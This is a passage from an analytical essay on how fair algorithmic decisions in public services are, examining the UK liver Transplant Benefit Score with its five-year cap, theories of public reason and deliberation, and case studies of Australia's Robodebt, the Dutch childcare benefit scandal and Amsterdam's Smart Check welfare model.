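| Years of life already had | 30 | 62 | 30-year-old |
| Responsibility for the illness | Perhaps some | None | 62-year-old |

Three of the five criteria favour the older patient, who is 62. That majority is a poor reason to choose them, because someone could add a sixth criterion that favours the younger patient and make it a tie.

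Putting the sickest patients first can lower survival after liver transplants, as it did in Germany. In 2006, Germany began ranking patients by MELD, a score that uses three blood measurements to estimate urgency. According to *Benefit in liver transplantation*, the average score at which patients received a liver rose from 25 to 34. Patients with scores above 30 do worse after a transplant, so overall survival fell. Specialists haven't agreed on an alternative. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues for scores that measure benefit, but accepts that there is still no consensus on whether benefit should count at all. Some people are uncomfortable about basing treatment on predicted outcomes.

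Responsibility is awkward because the same fact can support two arguments. Someone may want to give heavy drinkers lower priority for a liver transplant because they caused their own illness, or because they might drink again and damage the new liver. The argument about future drinking is about getting the most benefit from scarce organs, which *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* identifies as the main advantage of using behavioural predictions. A patient could answer that argument with evidence that they have stopped drinking, but nothing they do now could answer the argument about blame.

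### What the UK liver score counted

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list in its report on the ten years to March 2025. Before 2018, a liver went first to the local transplant centre, which usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Researchers then simulated allocation by need, by utility (how well patients do after a transplant) and by benefit (how much difference the transplant makes). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

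The national scheme based on that model began on 20 March 2018. When a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died, the scheme works as follows for most adults:

1. One statistical model estimates how long each suitable patient would survive over the next five years with this liver.
2. Another model estimates how long the patient would survive over the same five years on the waiting list.
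3. The program subtracts the second estimate from the first. NHS Blood and Transplant calls the difference the Transplant Benefit Score.
4. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the patient's doctors decline it, the next patient gets one.

The score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor, according to a presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant. The five-year limit affected younger patients more than this list of inputs would suggest. The score counts at most five years of benefit, about 1,826 days, however many decades the transplant would add. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had data for that period. In 2015, before the scheme started, a patient group warned officials that the cap would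 underestimate what younger people gain.

Researchers later modelled the score using the records of 1,808 patients in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. By standard measures the older and younger patients were equally ill, but their scores were very different:

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant (five-year limit) | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
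| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't subtract exactly. Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for both groups because most people live through the first five years. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a system meant to measure benefit was mostly measuring need.

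A liver specialist overstated the effect by telling the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. NHSBT replied that over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove the claim, but they don't show that the score treated this age group fairly, because they leave out how many young patients were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The waiting times are weaker evidence than the scores, since people who can survive longer without a transplant would wait longer under any rule based on urgency.

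The scheme's overall results are also hard to interpret. In the three years before the comparison begins, 10–11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6% for the scheme's first year, 12% for the year that began in March 2020, during the pandemic, and 8% for people who joined in 2023/24. Of those who joined in 2016/17, 71% got a transplant within a year, compared with 61% of those who joined in 2023/24. The scheme introduced national sharing and the new score together, and the supply of livers also varies, so we can't tell from these figures how much the score contributed.

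The scheme doesn't use the score for patients with "variant syndromes", who may need a transplant because of something like unbearable itching, which predicted survival doesn't capture. Instead, it randomly sets aside about a tenth of livers for them (491 of 4,910 in the review's count). This means nobody has to decide how many days of itching are as bad as losing a day of life, although someone still had to choose the 10% figure.

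### Reasons that others could accept

Narayanan and colleagues could accept an aim such as maximising years of life if the public had chosen it democratically. But people also need a way to tell whether the reasons given for such a decision are good enough.

The researcher Reuben Binns has applied public reason to automated decisions. He wants organisations and the people they make decisions about to appeal to principles that all reasonable people could accept. *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias* (Benton, 2022) describes the problem Binns wants to resolve. People lose out if the organisation's own values determine whether its explanation of a decision is adequate, but if their values determine it, anyone with unusual views could reject even a well-run system.

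Applied to our applicant, his account has four steps:

1. **The output.** The office tells her that her application scored 0.31 and that any score above 0.30 stops payment for six weeks. She now knows what happened, but not why it was acceptable.
2. **The model.** The office explains that two months' earnings didn't match, and that about 31% of past applications with similar scores contained a serious error or fraud. She can ask whether those cases are good evidence about hers. People can reasonably disagree about when a correlation justifies treating someone differently.
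3. **The objective.** The office states what the model predicts, what it wants the prediction for, and what limits it places on pursuing that aim.
4. **The reasons.** The office explains why the aim justifies the hold, in terms that she could accept even if she cares most about prompt payment.

"Checks keep money available for people who are entitled to it" is a good start on the fourth step, because she benefits too. "Our supplier recommended 0.30" gives her no reason, and she could reasonably reject "people in your district are dishonest." Applicants' objections must meet the same standard. Someone who used to get paid faster because officials shared his religion couldn't reasonably object when a new model ended that advantage.

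The office has no acceptable reason for holding our applicant's money when it has her employer's letter on file. It would also struggle to defend the general six-week hold unless it could show that paying first and checking afterwards loses too much money. But reasonable people could accept an argument for either threshold, so public reason rules out some policies without determining which of the rest is best. Stone and Mittelstadt also doubted that public reason could settle such choices.

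Binns considers the objection that offices don't need to justify themselves because democratic legislators already debate the rules on benefits and discrimination in public. He replies that legislators can't anticipate everything a changing system will do, and that an office is more likely to notice a problem if it has to state its aims and limits. The liver score supports his reply, since the five-year cap came from developers looking for usable data, and a public debate about health policy probably wouldn't have caught it. But an office shouldn't be the judge of its own reasons, so Binns's proposal needs a court, regulator or other outside body that can reject them.

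He also considers the objection that nobody can justify the output of a model they don't understand. He points out that many systems use fairly simple models, and that there are ways to explain a single output without understanding the whole model. If an organisation can offer no explanation, its justification may fail. He adds that knowing a system's goal sometimes matters more than knowing how it works.

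The liver score is good evidence for that last point. Experts can read its formulas, but when Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She learned how it treated younger people from a web app that calculates the score. The most important fact, that the score stops counting after five years, takes one sentence to explain. But knowing the goal wouldn't let our applicant correct a mistake in her own file.

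Benton argues that values can be discriminatory even if everyone shares them. Public reason relies on liberal values such as toleration and freedom of conscience, so it can't accommodate people who think that everyone should live by one religious truth. Benton worries that software that moderates social media could censor such people, and that later generations might see this as discrimination. Benton therefore wants each generation to audit its moral assumptions.

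The example is weaker than it could be, because many defenders of public reason openly accept that it excludes some illiberal views. British national insurance is a better one. For decades it treated married women largely as their husbands' dependants, and many men and women thought this was natural. A defender of public reason can reply that the test is what free and equal citizens could accept, whatever they agree on now, so a rule that gives wives a lower status fails even if it is popular. This is correct in theory, but in practice people have to apply the test using their own sense of what is reasonable, which is what Benton distrusts. Benton leaves the method of the audit for later work. An office could at least ask the people who are disadvantaged by a shared assumption what they think of it.

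### Learning what we value by choosing

The third step in Binns's account requires the office to state its objective. The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials can do this before they look at particular policies. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he considered an official who has to move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants suitable homes, and avoid friction with people in the areas they move to. Ranking these aims doesn't help much, because the official needs to know how much delay to accept for a given improvement in housing, and the answer changes with circumstances.

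Lindblom thought officials deal with conflicting values by comparing policies that differ only slightly. Suppose two policies do equally well on every aim except that one moves people a month sooner and the other finds better homes for ten families. The official has to decide only whether the month is worth more than the ten better homes. The official doesn't need a general theory of how to weigh speed against housing, and may not have known which mattered more until the choice came up. On this view, people choose their values and their policies at the same time.

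Developers have to give a model an objective before it produces any results for people to react to. This is a problem because an objective can sound sensible, such as giving each liver to the person who will gain the most, and people can still object to it once they see who gets the livers.

An article on a BMJ blog argues nearly the opposite, that algorithms are useful because they force us to state our values and how much weight to give each. It cites a new American system for allocating organs, which weights factors such as urgency and predicted survival. Explicit weights are easier to criticise, but people who are asked whether urgency should count for 25% or 35% of a score have little idea what they would be agreeing to.

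The best response is probably to treat the first objective as a draft, run it on past cases, and show people who would gain and who would lose before using it on anyone. British researchers did simulate rival liver schemes, but people can react only to the results they see, and a simulation that reports only total deaths and years of life won't show them what happens to 30-year-olds. Similarly, the benefits office would learn more by asking people to choose between 1,300 and 4,000 needless waits than by asking how they feel about "balance".

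Lindblom's method can also make people too cautious. An office that only compares a threshold of 0.30 with one of 0.28 may never think of paying first, which would help applicants far more than either threshold.

### Voting, and agreeing for different reasons

People may still disagree after they have seen what each policy does, and the obvious way to settle the matter is to vote. Doctors have nearly all the votes on liver allocation in the UK. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* give one vote to each transplant centre and one to a representative for child patients. If the voters can't reach a consensus, the majority decides. There are seven centres, so there are eight votes, none of them specifically for adult patients.

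Letting patients vote might not help the younger ones. The median age of adults joining the list is 55, and only about a quarter are under 46, so younger patients would be outvoted if everyone voted for their own interests.

Majorities can also be inconsistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways of allocating livers:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
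|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgency | Years gained | Time waited |
| B | Years gained | Time waited | Urgency |
| C | Time waited | Urgency | Years gained |

Suppose people are choosing a rule for setting priority. Two-thirds prefer urgency to years gained, two-thirds prefer years gained to time waited, and two-thirds prefer time waited to urgency. Whichever rule is chosen, most people would prefer another. If they vote on two rules at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

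People sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Rawls called a version of this an "overlapping consensus". As Benton explains, people with different moral and religious beliefs support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Lindblom saw the same thing in everyday politics, where American liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

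Something similar could happen with the liver score's five-year cap. One person might want to remove it so that transplants go to whoever gains the most years. Another might want to remove it because they think young people deserve a chance at the years older people have already had. These two could agree to remove the cap but still disagree about a 25-year-old who would live only six years after a transplant, because only the first person would rank that patient low. Their agreement also wouldn't give a 62-year-old who is close to death any reason to accept the change.

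In the benefits office, paying first is a good candidate for this kind of agreement if the office can recover most of the money. It would end the waits that concern people worried about hardship, without losing any of the 700 detections that matter to people worried about fraud.

A decision can also go ahead without a consensus. In a proposal Parker discusses, Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu suggest that when people disagree about treating a seriously ill child, a lawful treatment may proceed if at least one member of the medical team supports it after considering the facts and discussing them properly, and is willing to take over the child's care. This wouldn't work for livers, because one doctor's support for a patient would take the organ from another patient. But a benefits office could let any investigator who has read the whole file release a payment. Some fraudsters might find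 a lenient investigator and get paid, but people with a good case would wait less.

### Deliberation

A citizens' panel gives people more chance to change their minds than a vote does. The organisers choose members of the public, usually by lottery, and give them time to hear evidence, question experts and discuss the options before they make a recommendation. This fits Lindblom's argument, because the members can discover what they care about as they look at particular policies.

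In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues asked people to write down their opinions on a political question. A language model then drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support. The participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. A virtual assembly representative of the UK population produced similar results.

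That shows discussion can reduce disagreement, at least about the wording of a shared position. It doesn't show that the group ends up with a better answer, since people may converge on a mistake. Participants also had less at stake than someone waiting for a liver.

Public participation can reveal errors that experts miss, but it can be slow. Narayanan and colleagues describe how public involvement in designing an American kidney allocation system revealed flaws that its developers hadn't anticipated. The process took ten years, during which a much worse system stayed in use.

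More recent evidence from Britain comes mostly from consultation, in which people submit their views without having to discuss them with those who disagree. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) is a joint response by seven patient organisations to NHSBT's review of the liver scheme, and 103 people signed it within a week. It asked NHSBT to look beyond five years, reconsider the weight given to age, and take account of quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, had waited over three years and become too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. NHSBT couldn't have learned this from survival data. But a panel would also have had to consider the older patients who might get fewer livers under the changes. In late 2025, NHSBT statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025).

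Public pressure sometimes gets a quicker response. In December 2026, NHSBT announced that it would give children much higher priority for adult donors' hearts from the following week. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families complained that children waited five times as long. The change may well be right, but campaigns succeed partly because of sympathy and organisation, and sick children attract much more sympathy than people whose illness came from drinking.

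### Choosing without knowing who you are

In both panels and campaigns, people tend to favour rules that help them. Rawls proposed a thought experiment to remove this bias, in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill.

Weidinger and colleagues tried this in five studies with 2,508 participants, published in 2023 as *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. In one version, each participant joined a game in which four players collected wood. Some players had fields with many trees, and others had fields with few. An AI assistant could either concentrate on the dense fields, which would produce the most wood in total, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose between these principles,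 and others didn't.

Participants who didn't know their position were consistently more likely to choose to help the worst-off. Their attitudes to risk and their politics didn't adequately explain this. They also mentioned fairness more often, unprompted, when explaining their choices. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely than the others to keep their original choice, even if changing it would have benefited them. This is useful for an office that wants people to stand by a rule after they find out how it disadvantages them.

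In two experiments with 414 and 1,276 participants, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked people whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients during the pandemic. Some participants first considered what they would want if they didn't know whether they were old or young. This made people more willing to give priority to the young, and the effect was largest among older participants, who went from opposing that priority to supporting it.

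The two results are compatible, but they show that the veil removes one kind of bias without settling what to maximise. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed on the same question. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position, while Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rule with the best average result. In liver allocation, it isn't even obvious whether the worst-off patient is the 62-year-old with six months to live or the 30-year-old who may die at 32.

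The veil is easier to apply in the benefits office. Someone behind it might be an applicant with a correct application, who has about a 1.3% chance of a needless hold under the higher threshold and 4.1% under the lower one. They might also be a taxpayer who never applies. If the 300 extra bad claims would cost each taxpayer a few pence, many people would probably choose the higher threshold. But this is a guess, and the office would have to ask them. It should also tell them that recently moved applicants face a higher risk, because the average doesn't show this.

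Unlike participants in a veil-of-ignorance experiment, real people know their positions when a decision is made about them. If a claimant would have chosen a hold in such an experiment, that doesn't mean she has consented to it. The office can offer her hypothetical choice only as evidence that the rule doesn't simply favour the people who made it.

### What the office owes people who lose

People can still lose out under a fairly chosen rule. Parker uses the term "moral residue" for what remains after a difficult decision, and argues that regret, sympathy and practical support can be appropriate even if the decision was right. A patient who doesn't get a liver still needs care for their symptoms while they wait. They should also get an honest account of what the score measures. Telling them "you would gain less" is misleading if the score only counts gains within five years.

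They also need some way to challenge the rule or its application. Appeals to a national panel can let patients join the liver list even if they don't meet the usual criteria, and the panel approved 128 of 149 between 2011 and 2020. But according to Narayanan and colleagues, Meredith found that doctors couldn't override her score and that she had no way to appeal it. An NHSBT committee monitors the scheme itself. In May 2023, after a discussion there, NHSBT stopped the score from depending on whether the patient was already in hospital.

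A benefits office can do more because it can repay money. Applicants who filled in the form correctly but still had to wait were made worse off for everyone else's benefit. The office should pay them what it owes with interest and cover costs such as late fees on rent. If this came to £100 each, compensation would cost £130,000 a year at the higher threshold and £400,000 at the lower one. The office would then have to count some of the harm of waiting when it chose a threshold. Compensation afterwards wouldn't make up for an eviction, so the office should also offer emergency payments during the hold.

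The office also owes our applicant an admission that it made a mistake. She waited because nobody opened a letter, not because the office acted on a reasonable view about fraud that she doesn't share.

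## Three benefit systems judged at both levels

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt scheme that became known as Robodebt. It demanded money from people who owed nothing, whereas the invented office delayed paying our applicant money it owed her. An evaluator can ask the same questions about both: was the single decision right, can anyone defend the rule as applied to everyone, did the institution have the right to act, and what could it say to the people affected? These questions also apply to the Dutch childcare benefit and to Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

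### Robodebt

Robodebt made no predictions and learned nothing from past cases. The judge who approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, described how it worked:

1. The department obtained a person's income for a period from the tax office.
2. It divided that income evenly between the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefit.
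4. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why. If they didn't give enough information, the department decided that they owed a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She truthfully reports zero income for each fortnight on benefit. The tax office has correctly recorded A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

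To see what this does to her, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100:

| | Real income | Averaged income | Benefit due on real income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | Not claiming | Not claiming |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

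The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, and demand A$5,850. The average is too low for the first half of the year by as much as it is too high for the second. But she claimed nothing in the first half, so only the error in the second half affects her.

An evaluator can judge this decision without a panel of ethicists. She reported her income correctly, and the department had no evidence that she earned anything while on benefit. It still left her to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips she had thrown away years before. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

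Her case was typical. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Whiteford adds that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

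According to Beach's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

Some people the scheme contacted did owe money. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of an earlier settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), counts about 648,000 people in the class action. The settlement excluded about 202,000 of them from payment because officials had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records. A mismatch with tax data could therefore be a reason to check someone's payslips, but the department wrongly treated the mismatch itself as the debt.

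### What Robodebt's officials knew

The department had no legal power to do this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced how government lawyers' warnings about this were dropped. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department, pointed out that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the government would keep assessing income in the same way. Ministers expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

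Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but that didn't stop the department from using it either. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but the same calculation produced debts for thousands of others. An evaluator who checked only whether people could appeal and sometimes won would have found no problem.

Judges' accounts of what officials knew changed as documents came out. In 2021, the Federal Court called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials knew it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents. Lawyers for the victims used them to add a claim that five senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled, so no trial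 tested that claim. The officials' personal blame depends on whether the claim is true, but a department that receives correct legal advice and acts against it for four years has failed, whether through dishonesty or confusion.

The government publicly justified the scheme as a way to stop cheating. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Many reasonable people, including people on benefits, want the government to recover overpayments, but that doesn't justify collecting money from someone who was never overpaid. Even someone who cares only about fraud has no use for a method that can't tell who was overpaid and who wasn't.

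Redress has been slow. The government cancelled the averaged debts, promised to refund the A$751 million, and paid A$112 million in the 2021 settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation. People who had repaid averaged debts they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence and ask for more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. On current projections, the last payments will arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme started. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion.

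### The Dutch childcare benefit

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount later. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

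From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although parents living legally in the country could qualify without it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

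Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. The bills were so large because the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit pays €8,000 and the parents should pay €2,000, but they can prove only €1,800. A proportionate rule would reclaim the benefit on the missing €200, which at 80% is €160. The all-or-nothing rule reclaims €8,000. Changing one part of the system at a time separates the harm done by the model from the harm done by the repayment rule:

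| | Who gets checked | Bill for the missing €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model, all-or-nothing repayment | Non-Dutch parents more often | €8,000 |
| Random checks, all-or-nothing repayment | Everyone equally often | €8,000 |
| Risk model, proportionate repayment | Non-Dutch parents more often | €160 |

Removing the model would have spread the harm more fairly, but a family that got caught would have suffered just as much. Removing the repayment rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin, but non-Dutch parents would still have faced more suspicion. Together the two did more damage than either would have alone, because the people the model selected were the ones who got the €8,000 bills.

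Some of the harm didn't involve a model. In 2014, officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used it, without first establishing what each family had done. The tax authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a payment plan. The figure of 35,000 doesn't separate parents the model selected from those officials chose in other ways, so it doesn't measure the harm the model did.

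### Courts that agreed with the tax authority

Unlike Robodebt's victims, who could win at a tribunal, Dutch parents usually lost their appeals. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the tax authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, although Parliament hadn't amended the law. In its own 2021 review, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. The tax authority had also withheld relevant documents from some parents and from the courts, so judges sometimes ruled without all the facts.

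This is a problem for the order of questions in this evaluation, which asks whether an institution has legal authority. Before October 2019, an evaluator who asked this about the all-or-nothing rule would have found that the country's top administrative court clearly supported it. The earlier questions were more useful, because anyone who worked through the bill for one family that was €200 short could see that it was grossly disproportionate, whatever the courts said. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that 232 families from the suspected agency had been treated with disproportionate harshness.

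The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) criticised the tax authority and ministers, parliament for passing laws that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for failing to protect people. Politicians had wanted a tough approach after news reports in 2013 about a Bulgarian gang that made false benefit claims. Such fraud is a good reason to check that claimants exist and use the childcare they claim for, but it doesn't justify making a family whose children did attend nursery repay fifty times the amount in doubt. For years, the tax authority's best justification was that the law required it.

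### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials knew about these cases when they started work on Smart Check in 2019. In the city's existing process, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, call the applicant in or visit the home. An investigation can delay payment. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and that a larger share of investigations would find errors. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

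Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model's design in detail, because the city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on its own data. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up separate contributions from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as worth investigating.

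A high score alone didn't stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third made the decision. This was much better than our applicant's automatic hold.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce any unfairness in them. Investigators had also marked more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The training data therefore contained a much higher share of suspicious cases than the model would process in use.

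### Testing for bias and reweighting

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
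| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The city chose to equalise the third row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a humane choice, but it doesn't give honest applicants in each group an equal chance of avoiding a flag. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's standard, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would have a 37% chance of being flagged and an honest Dutch applicant a 28% chance.

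The original model failed even the city's standard. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. Past cases in which investigators had found a problem counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not, while cases in which they had found nothing were weighted the opposite way. This weakened the association in the data between problems and facts that were common among non-Western applicants.

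Reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities, but the city hadn't checked how it would affect full-time parents. The model already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and reweighting made it worse for them.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

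### What happened in the pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators, although it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, and the city could have raised it, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

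Some of the 22% gap may have been due to chance. Suppose 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them overall. It would then have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, and a difference that small could easily arise with an unbiased model. If it wrongly flagged 20%, the numbers would be about 176 women and 144 men, which is harder to attribute to chance. On its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the city itself calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

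That account also says the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them, so the city couldn't compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot couldn't serve its main purpose. The journalists' version is better documented because they published the underlying figures, but either way the city didn't have clear evidence that the model was an improvement.

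### The council that said no

The city had consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. In late 2021 the city first showed the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The Participation Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

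The council argued that using age and similar facts to estimate someone's risk of fraud was discriminatory. It thought processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control. In response, the city dropped age and some other inputs, then went ahead with the project. Elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

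Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought reweighting couldn't work as officials hoped. A model could treat migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one neighbourhood, and fairness is harder to test in smaller groups.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The elected council agreed the following April. The work had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

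Stopping the project left the decisions to caseworkers, whose biases the city had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that going back to them was also a decision. He is right, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' bias. But this isn't a fair criticism of the Participation Council. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, told journalists that the council had always complained about discrimination in the old process.

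### Would a better pilot have answered the council?

A better pilot could have answered the objection about bias, or at least shown how serious it was. Caseworkers and the model would have had to screen the same applications separately. Investigators would have had to check the flagged applications without knowing who or what had flagged them, along with a random sample of those that nobody flagged. The pilot would also have had to be much bigger. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,600 of them contain about 48 frauds, far too few to compare detection rates for migrant women with those for everyone else. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, and the objection about bias was a good reason for it.

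The proportionality objection is only partly about facts. A pilot can count how many people the city has to investigate to find one fraud. Suppose the answer is eight with caseworkers and five with the model. The council could accept both numbers and still think it wrong to score every applicant for that improvement, since most of them have done nothing suspicious. An official who cares more about fraud could reasonably disagree. More data wouldn't resolve their disagreement, though it would help them see what it was about.

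The council objected partly to the running of a pilot, so no pilot could have answered its objection about democratic control. It wanted elected politicians to decide whether the city should score applicants before officials started scoring them. A longer pilot would have scored more people without settling that question. The city could have held the political debate in 2019, when it had spent very little and could easily have chosen something else. De Zwart suggested one alternative, an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The city would still have to process personal data, but a false positive would mean that someone received an unnecessary letter.

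### Which question found which failure

| System | Question | Failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Was the single decision right? | The department demanded money that people didn't owe | One worked example with uneven earnings |
| Robodebt | Did the institution have the authority? | Averaging had no legal basis | Government lawyers' advice in 2014 |
| Robodebt | Did appeals change the rule? | The department ignored the tribunal's reasoning | Repeated rulings against the same method |
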